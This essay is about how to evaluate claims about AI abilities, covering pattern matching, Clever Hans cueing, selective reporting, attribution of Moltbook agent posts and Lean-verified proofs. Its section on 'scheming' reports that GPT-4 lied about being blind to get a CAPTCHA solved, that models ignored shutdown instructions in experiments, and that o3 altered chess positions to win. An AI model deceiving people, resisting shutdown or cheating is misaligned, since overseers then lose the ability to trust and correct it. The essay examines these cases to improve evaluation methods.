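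Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, consider a doctor who has to decide whether to trust an unusual diagnosis from a model. Knowing that the model matches patterns doesn't help, because that is equally true when its diagnosis is ludicrous. The doctor needs to know whether the patterns follow the causes of the disease or only the wording of the case notes. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who draws this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name. A sceptic could draw the distinction and still refuse to use the word "understanding", but would need the same test as everyone else.

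Such a test has to specify which patterns are meant. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests a strict version of the sceptical view, that a model's behaviour depends only on which symbols tend to occur together. In one experiment, the researchers gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts included the list but asked for an ordinary English story, while others asked for a story in a new language built from the pairs. If models only repeat the symbols they have been shown, both prompts should produce many rare pairs. In the typical story by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 57% after the second. The Llama model tested, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference.

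For GPT-4o, that is strong evidence against the strict version, which few careful sceptics would defend. Zimmerman and colleagues call their results an existence proof of some abstraction, not evidence of human-like understanding.

### Making sense of nonsense

Some researchers accept that models match patterns but deny that this counts against the models. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with invented ones such as "phlaint". They kept the word order, endings such as "-ing", and small words such as "the" and "with". They asked language models to translate the result into normal English.

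The first test used Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which is full of invented words. Models recognised it even when Carroll's nonsense words were replaced with new ones, but the poem is famous and has a distinctive shape. A passage about American law was harder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the point that federal law overrides conflicting state law, but turned an example about hearing-aid labels into one about cigarettes. The passage came from the supplement to a published paper, so the model may have seen it in training.

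To make sure Gemini hadn't seen the text in training, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used a sports report on the day it appeared. Gemini correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into 88 receptions for 884 yards. But it named the wrong teams and changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth", nearly the opposite.

They also used a recent Reddit post by someone who had eaten Dutch breakfast bacon and wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a post by someone who had tasted the flavouring MSG in the United States and wondered whether it was safe. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3's version was about Dutch smoked beef, and most of the rest matched the original. In a passage from an unpublished story, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" became "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

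Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain this through constructions, the patterns that make up a language, from single words to sentence templates such as "someone gave someone something". Each construction allows many meanings, but a whole paragraph of them allows few. People similarly use the surrounding words to read a blurred one. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern-matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

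The sports report rules out verbatim recall but not interpolation, since Gemini was trained on a great many sports reports. The researchers' own explanation is close to interpolation. Vagueness is a more difficult rival explanation, because the reader decides whether a question about MSG preserves the sense of a question about bacon, and a reader who has just seen the original will easily find a resemblance. Someone could instead show the translation to judges who haven't seen the original and ask them to pick the original from ten posts about doubtful food. Guessing would succeed one time in ten. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report an automatic similarity score for 150 other passages, but any two football reports are somewhat similar, so that score needs to be compared with the score for mismatched pairs.

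These translations support a conclusion about intelligence only if people do the same thing, and the evidence for that here is mostly analogy. People seem to be worse than the models at recovering such texts, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say they don't yet know why. They also use "pattern" so broadly that it's hard to imagine a result that would show a system doing anything other than pattern-matching. Still, the translations are a good reply to the argument that a model can't recover meaning because it matches patterns. They don't show that pattern-matching is enough for every kind of reasoning, but it doesn't have to be enough to count as an "ingredient" of intelligence.

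In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios and asked which of two completions was more likely. People averaged 71% correct, and the same items tended to be hard for both people and models. In a follow-up, people read that coffee was on a table and Ali turned on the stove. Asked whether the coffee would get warmer or colder, 79% correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew.

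If such lapses prove that a model isn't reasoning, they prove the same about people. But the stew question may partly measure assumptions about storytelling. Readers assume that a storyteller mentions a stove for a reason, just as ELIZA's users assumed that its remarks had a purpose, and the obvious reason is that Ali is heating the stew. The most accurate models also resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people made, so similar errors are weak evidence that the best models reason as people do.

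### From a test to an ability

A model can pass a test fairly and still lack the ability in the test's title. Construct validity is how well a test measures the general ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and distinguishes several aspects of construct validity. A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the ability, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of that ability. Its results should also agree with the results of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with those of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

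*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to mathematical reasoning, which has many benchmarks. If they all measure the same ability, a model's scores on them should converge. But convergence alone could mislead, because larger models tend to do better at most things. A mathematics test might therefore rank models in much the same order as a trivia quiz.

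People who have one ability usually have related ones, so a doctor who explains a disease well can probably diagnose it. Queloz and Beckmann warn against making this inference about language models. Many internal mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel in a model, and it may use different ones to explain a disease well and to diagnose it well. A claim about a model's ability should therefore list the tasks it covers and not rely on a word like "pharmacology".

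Melanie Mitchell drew on research with animals and babies for a lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives six principles, which in brief are:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
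3. Vary the test items in new ways, for example by setting letter puzzles in a reordered alphabet.
4. Find out how the system produces its answers.
5. Separate competence from performance, since a system can have an ability and fail for an unrelated reason.
6. Study the errors, and treat negative results as results.

Mitchell thinks the principle about control experiments is perhaps the most important, and that AI evaluators largely ignore it. In a 2007 study she uses as an example, babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up in some scenes, and another pushed it down in others. The babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the scenes with the helper, which the first team's controls had not accounted for. When it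 bounced in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The original study's first author answered with further experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

### A claim written out

An assessor could use invented medicines and describe how each one acts. In half of 200 questions, the first medicine blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down the second, so the second's level in the blood should rise. In the other half, the first blocks an unrelated enzyme, so the second's level should stay the same. Some of the invented medicines closely resemble a real one that behaves differently. The assessor fills in the form before seeing any answers. The thresholds are a matter of judgement.

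| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | Working out from a description whether one medicine raises the blood level of another |
| Range | Written descriptions in English of two medicines that the liver breaks down |
| Conditions | One named model version, no web search, one reply per question |
| If the model has the ability | At least 90 of 100 right in each half |
| If it relies on recall | About 50 of 100 right in each half, since no text about these medicines exists |
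| If it interpolates | Errors mainly where an invented medicine resembles a real one that behaves differently |
| If it uses a shortcut ("blocked enzyme" means "rises") | Nearly all right in one half and nearly all wrong in the other |
| Guard against steering | A script asks every question in the same words, and the assessor keeps every reply |
| Guard against vagueness | The model must answer "rises" or "stays the same" |
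| The claim fails if | The model gets fewer than 80 right in either half |
| Undecided if | Neither half falls below 80 but at least one falls below 90; the assessor repeats the test with new questions |

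## Keeping every output and finding the human's share

The assessor in that example keeps every reply because a hand-picked reply can mislead even if nobody changed a word of it. Suppose a model produces a striking output by luck 2% of the time. In 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one striking output is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Someone who tries 100 times and posts only the best result will therefore usually have something impressive, and readers can't tell from it whether the model succeeds 2% of the time or every time.

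The same arithmetic works for a critic who is looking for absurd mistakes.

Selective reporting can happen without anyone intending it. If one output in fifty is striking and a thousand people each try one prompt, about twenty of them will see a striking output, and those twenty are the most likely to post screenshots. Each can truthfully say that it happened on the first try.

A report of a striking output should therefore disclose:

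- every prompt, including any standing instructions to the model and any prompts that the tester abandoned
- every output, or a random sample if there are too many to publish
- the number of tries, and how the tester decided when to stop
- every edit, including cuts
- the rule for choosing which outputs to show, ideally fixed beforehand

Selection can be a legitimate part of the method. If a model finds a valid proof in 2% of its attempts and a program can check proofs, the model and the checker together can prove the theorem, and 100 attempts will probably be enough. But when a poet picks the best of 100 poems written by a model, the result depends partly on the poet's taste. Someone who can't tell a good poem from a bad one would end up with much worse poems from the same model.

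### Clever Hans

A person can also give away the answer without meaning to. In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing sums, reading clocks and naming composers, all by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected the trainer of signalling, but Hans could also answer when the trainer was away, and investigators concluded that year that the abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to cues his questioners gave unintentionally. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes two of his experiments that were decisive.

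In one experiment, Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans failed when the questioner didn't. A horse that can add doesn't need the questioner to know the sum, so Hans had to be getting the answers from the questioner. In the other, Pfungst varied whether Hans could see the questioner's face. Hans failed when he couldn't see it, so he was getting the answers by sight. Questioners showed small signs of tension and relaxation as Hans tapped, and he used these to tell when to stop. Pfungst couldn't suppress the signs even when he tried.

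Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, draws the lesson that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. Beran also describes a more recent case in which handlers of dogs trained to find drugs or explosives reported more alerts in places they wrongly believed contained the scent. Beran concludes that the handlers' beliefs affected the dogs. Since the handlers also reported the alerts, their beliefs may have partly affected their reporting instead, which is another reason to have someone else do the scoring.

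A user who objects only to wrong replies gives the answer away to a language model, even though the model can't see the user's face. If the model keeps changing its guess, it will eventually stop at the right answer, as Hans did.

A tester can adapt Pfungst's experiments by finding a user who doesn't know the answer, or by having the user ask "are you sure?" after every reply, right or wrong. If the model then does much worse, the user was probably supplying part of the answer. Every version of the test should start with the same question, because a user who doesn't know the subject may also ask less clearly.

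### A chimpanzee's "water bird"

Selection and cueing can occur together, as they did when psychologists tried to teach language to apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) retells this history as a warning to AI researchers. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". If she was combining two known signs to name something new, she was using a central feature of human language.

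But Washoe may simply have signed "water" for the water and "bird" for the swan. To decide between these readings, we would need to know how often Washoe paired signs and how many of the pairs made no sense. The researchers mostly recorded the most impressive feats, without asking how often such feats would happen by chance. They were also fond of the animals. The Gardners raised Washoe like a child, and Francine Patterson, who taught the gorilla Koko, called herself Koko's mother.

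Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, tried to get the same result with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, and hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. Unlike the others, he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. After watching the videos for many hours, he found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim to make the signs that suited the situation.

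One of the longer utterances in Nim's complete record is a 16-sign request for an orange that begins "Give orange me give eat orange". Terrace suggested that Nim had learned to keep signing more or less at random until the treat arrived. Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published these results in 1979. The results are strong evidence about Nim because they include his failures as well as his successes. There is no such count of successes and failures for "water bird", so that case remains open.

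### Claims about "scheming"

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on AI "scheming" has repeated some of these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. Their closest parallel to "water bird" is the story that OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by pretending to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

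Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing control conditions. In some experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. If it sometimes ignores the instruction to shut down, the researchers report that it resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues propose comparing this with a harmless conflict, in which the model has to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the first result shows only that models respond inconsistently to conflicting instructions.

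They make a similar point about a study of cheating at chess, which counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when such moves may just be bad ones. But they accept the study's conclusion about OpenAI's o3, because the model tried to alter the position on the board in 74% of games.

Summerfield and colleagues argue largely from selected examples, which is what they accuse others of doing. They say that not every criticism applies to every study, but they don't count how many studies have each fault.

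A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments welcomed the call for more rigour, but replied that the need for controls depends on the question. Controls are essential for finding out how readily a model misbehaves, because the right instructions can produce almost any rate of misbehaviour. A single demonstration may be enough to show that a model can do something, if the behaviour is too complex to be an accident. One counterexample refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also denied that the experimenters had played down how contrived their scenarios were, since they had acknowledged this prominently.

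The reply is right about counterexamples, but one demonstration can show a model's capability only if readers can see what the people involved contributed. If the researcher suggested the lie to GPT-4, the story shows that the model can follow a suggestion, but if nobody did, it shows that the model can come up with a lie itself. A complete transcript would settle which of these happened, without any statistics.

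### Moltbook

The same problem arose on a much larger scale after Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. AI agents are programs that let a language model carry out tasks with little supervision. People set up agents with a free program called OpenClaw, gave them instructions and sent them to Moltbook to post and comment. Within days the forum had manifestos against humanity, posts about the agents' own consciousness, and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

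*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post complaining to the other agents that every "consciousness spiral" appears while the agent's owner is away from the computer. The post continues: "You're not exercising agency. You're filling the gap." Readers may see this as a machine reflecting on its situation, an owner's joke, or a model imitating a cynical Reddit user.

Readers can't tell from a post's text who was responsible for it. An owner could dictate a post word for word, choose its topic, give the agent a personality, or just tell it to have fun. Moltbook also suggested topics to the agents, including "AI/agent life". For a time, a security hole let people post directly as any agent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, states that its data cannot separate autonomous agents from those that people directed or operated.

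Selection made this worse, because people outside the forum saw only the screenshots that others had chosen. By 31 January the forum was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, so even something that happens in one post in 10,000 would appear about four times daily. The number of agents was also a poor guide to the number of people behind them. According to *MoltGraph* (2026), 2,328 agents were linked to one account on X, which belonged to Moltbook's creator.

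In *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued early on that the models had written most of the material, because there were too many comments, arriving too quickly, for people to have written them all. When he sent his own agent to the forum, its comments were also much like the others. He added that any particularly interesting post might still have started with a human.

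In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 days of activity and found that about half of the posts that received comments got their first within a minute. That speed is still good evidence that software produced the comments, but it doesn't show that the agents chose their subjects, because an owner can write "start a religion" once and leave the model to produce hundreds of posts.

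In his follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander looked for causes and effects outside the forum rather than asking whether the agents meant what they wrote. For example, he asked whether an agent that complains about working on a cryptocurrency site is really working on one, and whether it avoids such work when it next has a choice. His overall verdict was "not too real yet". When one agent thanked another for a new way of working and recalled spending "weeks" debating software designs, Alexander concluded that it had invented the story, because no agent of the time could think about a design for weeks. He also looked for the prompts behind the posts, but found only four people or agents willing to discuss them, and most of the prompts amounted to "be crazy" or "go viral".

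### Reading the timestamps

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the times of the posts. An OpenClaw agent wakes up at regular intervals (initially at least four hours on Moltbook), looks at the forum and may post. Its owner can also tell it to post at any moment. Li reasoned that agents would post regularly unless their owners intervened.

Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. If an agent always waits exactly four hours, the coefficient is 0. If its gaps are half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours, the average is still four hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.8 hours and the coefficient about 1.4. Li sorted the agents as follows:

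| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares cover the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, which were about 18% of the agents in the data.

Li used a shutdown to check the method. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the security hole, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it reopened. Li expected the agents with closely involved owners to come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li doesn't reconcile the 36.9% with the 54.8%.

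Li then searched for keywords to find the first post on each of six viral themes, and compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after it:

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in the theme's share | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
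| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". This may be true, but the timestamps are weak evidence for it.

One problem is that the shutdown itself can make a regular agent look human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second from the data, but not the gap that the shutdown caused. If an agent has 30 gaps between posts, 29 of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours (Li's figure for the shutdown), its coefficient is about 1.35, and Li's method classifies this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. The start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart, and a shutdown of that length would raise the coefficient to about 1.87.

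Li's figures fit this explanation. In two short periods after the restart, 47.9% and then 39.3% of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Li attributes part of the difference to irregularities that appear only over longer periods, but an uncorrected shutdown gap would also produce it.

The same gap undermines the check, because any agent that posted before the shutdown and again soon after it has a long gap in its record and so tends to look irregular, whoever controlled it. Li also gives two accounts of the restart. In one, the human-influenced agents returned first, and in the other, agents on automatic schedules resumed before the owners got involved. If either order counts as confirmation, the shutdown can't test the method.

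Moltbook's instructions also changed during the study. *Form Without Function* reports that on 5 February the platform told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half-hour for two days would have a coefficient of about 1.1, even with no human involvement.

Software can also act irregularly, in bursts separated by long pauses. In *Form Without Function*, 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents had irregular timing, but their typical gaps were so short that a person could hardly have been producing the posts and comments. One agent's typical gap was about a hundredth of a second. This result is not directly comparable with Li's, which excluded comments because agents can write them in reaction to others. Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy, since an owner can schedule posts written by hand.

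Li also checked the posts for signs of human prompting, such as promotional language, reports of finished tasks and forced talk about being an AI. These signs were almost unrelated to timing (Cramér's V was 0.04, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li takes this to mean that content and timing capture different kinds of human influence. But the result would look the same if one or both didn't measure human influence at all. Li had no posts of known origin, and acknowledges that the method therefore hasn't been tested directly.

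Tracing the six themes adds less than it seems to. Li emphasises that none began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify only four of the first posters, and only 15.3% of all classified agents counted as autonomous. Four agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). A fall in a theme's popularity is also ambiguous. Talk of "my human" fell further than three of the themes Li calls human-seeded, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption to the platform's suggestions. Some themes may also have gone out of fashion.

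In places, Li relies on an impression of the text. Li calls the first post on consciousness consistent with "careful human composition" and sees signs of human creativity in the absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding announcement, but language models can write absurd announcements too. The owner of the agent behind Crustafarianism said that the agent founded the religion "while I slept", which Alexander doubted. Readers can't check the owner's claim without the agent's instructions and logs.

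Some of the other evidence in the paper is better. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into several viral screenshots and either traced them to human marketing accounts or found that the posts had never existed. Unlike a general measure of timing, this links particular posts to particular people. Li also found that four accounts had produced 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which points to a common script. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

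### What the owners contributed

Alexander and Li disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If an owner tells an agent to post about consciousness and the model writes the post, Alexander can say the model wrote it and Li can say a human was behind it. Asking what the human and the model each contributed is more useful than asking whether a post is "really" from an AI.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) asked owners this question in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewing 11 and surveying another 53. They mostly chose owners whose agents wrote unusually varied or distinctive posts. Of those surveyed, 53% had supplied material of their own and 45% had given the agent a persona. One interviewee had provided theology, an invented pseudo-religion and slug biology, and was surprised when themes appeared that he had "never explicitly told it" about. By his account, someone who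 saw only those posts would be wrong to conclude either that the model had invented a religion from nothing or that he had written the sermons himself.

The interviews suggest that owners influence their agents mostly through material, general direction and limits, and less through individual posts. But Lai and colleagues had to rely on what owners remembered and chose to tell them, because Moltbook doesn't record who drafted a post. The sample is also a weak basis for conclusions about the typical owner.

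Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that outsiders can never tell for certain whether an agent wrote a single post by itself, because a hidden instruction could have produced the same text at the same time. They allow one partial exception. If an agent responds to unexpected news faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted alone, though a slow response isn't evidence either way.

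According to their argument, the text and timing of a post can't prove whether it came from an instruction, but they can still be evidence. A post that repeats its owner's sales pitch is more likely to come from an instruction than a random remark about the weather is. The argument also depends on the instructions staying hidden. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that a platform could resolve part of the problem by publishing them.

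Researchers can test some claims by collecting new posts, without working out who was behind the existing ones. To find out whether agents bring up consciousness unprompted, a researcher could start 200 new agents on a private copy of the forum, tell each one to post whatever it likes, and keep every post. Only half the agents would receive the platform's topic suggestions, and none would see the others' posts. People who don't know which group a post came from would count the agents that raised the subject.

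If 40 of the 100 agents with suggestions raised the subject, but only one of the 100 without them did, the suggestions would be the main cause. If the numbers were 40 and 38, the models would be raising it without prompting from an owner or the platform, though they might still have picked it up from the many stories about conscious machines in their training text. Alexander ran a small version of this experiment with his own agent, but had no comparison group.

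## Scoring without knowing the source

In the experiment proposed for Moltbook, people would still have to read every post and decide whether it brings up consciousness. But some claims about a model don't depend on a reader's judgement. If a model writes a program, someone can run it. If it proposes a new material, a laboratory can make and measure it. If it writes a mathematical proof, a computer may be able to check every step.

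### Proofs, programs and laboratory results

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem in Lean, then each step of the proof. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and accepts the proof only if every one follows from what came before under fixed rules, so the author's reputation and the elegance of the writing make no difference.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields from an unreleased model. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and it has a Lean version.

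Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each rule links two variables so that either one's value determines the other's. If some solution obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by picking a value for one variable, following the rules from there, and trying another value if that leads to a contradiction. According to the conjecture, the puzzle becomes very hard when every solution has to break a few rules. Specifically, it conjectures that with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some solution obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles in which no solution obeys more than 1%. (NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.) The same goes for any other two percentages, however close to 100 and 0. As the computer scientist Scott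 Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and started reading OpenAI's paper that night. She found it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without an AI's help. Many citations seemed irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how that was possible given known impossibility results. To find two basic properties of one construction, she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra, which pieced them together from claims throughout the paper.

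Experienced referees recognise bad proofs by these signs. A referee who relied on them would have wrongly rejected the paper, since the Lean version passes. GPT-3's critics risked the same kind of false negative when they judged it by a silly sentence, but here the reader was one of the world's experts on the problem and a computer could check the answer.

Lean does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. As SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI announced an earlier batch of ten results, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly writes "whole numbers" instead of "primes", Lean will accept a trivial proof. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement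 and its definitions are usually far shorter.

Many of the results in the October release have no Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of these "could have issues", according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. An article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and corrected another 14 because of a sign error. Anyone who uses the release as evidence of what the model can do should count the results with a Lean version separately.

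The check shows that the result on the Unique Games Conjecture is correct. Because the problem was open, the model is very unlikely to have copied a finished proof from its training text. But one proof does not show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, and a claim about general mathematical ability depends on that too.

It also leaves open whether anyone understands the result. Less than a month before the release, Terence Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing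 and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will mass-produce true statements faster than people can understand them.

Solving a famous problem had good construct validity as a test of insight as long as the people who solved it could explain how. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that three computer scientists had published a related result of their own in September, hurrying because of rumours about the AI proof. By contrast, other researchers could ask those three why their argument works.

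The medallists' declaration is about what mathematicians gain from a proof. It doesn't address whether models understand mathematics, though sceptics sometimes cite it as evidence that they don't. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding, and even of valid proof, have always changed. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, which took human mathematicians decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. This shows that mathematicians already accept results that no single person fully understands. Still, many people each understood a part of that classification, and on 7 October nobody could say the same of most of OpenAI's proofs.

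Passing tests is weaker evidence that code is correct than a Lean check is for a proof, because the tests cover only some cases. A sorting program can pass a thousand tests on lists without repeated numbers and then fail on a list that has them. Laboratory results need a baseline. Suppose three of a model's 20 proposed compounds kill a bacterium. That is impressive if none of a chemist's 20 proposals do, but not if four of 20 compounds picked at random from the same shelf do.

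### A procedure for readers

Most outputs have no such check. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can find the main weakness in the design of an experiment. The model reads 100 descriptions of experiments and writes a short comment on each. Somebody has to judge whether the comments are insightful, and an assessor can organise that as follows:

1. Write the scoring guide, with examples of each score, and try it out on practice comments that won't count.
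2. Prepare 100 sham comments, and don't tell the raters how many there are.
3. Remove names, logos and unusual formatting, give every comment a code number, and shuffle them.
4. Have at least three raters score all the comments separately, without talking to each other.
5. Match the code numbers to the sources only after all the scores are in, and publish the agreement between raters along with the scores.

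The sham comments take the most thought. A good source is the new model's own comments on other experiments, with the subject matter changed to fit. These sound as expert as the real comments and are as long, but the model wrote them without seeing the experiment in question. Comments from a clumsy old model would work less well, because raters could spot them by their grammar and the test would measure fluency. A sham remark such as "the sample may not be representative" will sometimes fit anyway. Raters' scores for such remarks show how much praise a model can get by being vague.

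Hiding the source matters because names influence both human and AI judges, as the test with Queneau's stories showed. But removing the name may not be enough, because someone who reads a lot of AI text may recognise a model by phrases it often uses. The assessor should therefore ask the raters afterwards to guess where each comment came from. If their guesses are about as accurate as chance, the source was well hidden. If they are right 80% of the time, they may have recognised the source while scoring.

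Experts judging blind can prefer a model's work to that of other experts. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors preferred the AI-written reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did an AI judge.

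This is good evidence that editors value such reviews, and enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to be the reason, since the source was hidden. It doesn't show whether the reviews' criticisms were right. An editor can quickly see that a review is thorough and polite, but has to work through the paper to find out whether an objection is mistaken. Researchers could test the reviewers' accuracy by planting errors in papers and counting how many each reviewer finds and how many nonexistent errors each reports.

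### What raters reward

Raters can miss mistakes even when they don't know which model they are reading. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds. The evaluators were supposed to score qualities such as correctness, relevance, consistency and groundedness (whether sources support the answer) separately, but they often merged them into one general impression that depended a lot on how fluent and well organised the answer was. Plausible-looking references made answers seem more credible and could hide distortions of meaning. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on these surface cues and let more wrong but well-written answers pass.

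Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the scoring method from round to round, moving from rating scales to checklists. The evaluators' scoring may therefore have drifted because the material was harder, because the scoring method changed, or because they were tired of checking. The finding that they confused the criteria doesn't depend on which of these caused the drift.

A scoring guide can help if its questions require raters to look something up. A rater can answer "Are the sources credible?" after a glance at the list of references, so a better question is "Does the first reference exist, and does it support the sentence it follows?" It also helps to have one group of raters score correctness against an answer key and another group score the writing, so that a rater who enjoys the style can't raise the mark for accuracy.

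Length can impress readers the same way references can. To test this, an assessor can pad 30 of the comments to twice their length without adding new points. One group of raters scores the short versions and another scores the padded ones. If the padded versions score higher, the guide needs changing before anyone uses it to compare a verbose model with a terse one.

Presentation can also count against a model. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes an earlier test in which experts spent about an hour per question comparing professional work by humans and by AI without knowing which was which. The human work won narrowly, mainly because the models formatted their results badly or didn't follow the instructions exactly. Factual errors mattered less. A client may have good reason to reject a badly formatted report, but someone who wants to know whether the model can do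 the analysis needs to score the analysis separately.

### Agreement between raters

Two raters who each say "insightful" or "not insightful" will agree on some comments by luck. If both call 85% of all comments insightful, they will agree on nearly three quarters of them even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

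It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The table shows two pairs of raters who each scored 100 comments.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "insightful" | 40 | 75 |
| Only the first rater does | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater does | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 40 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
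| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

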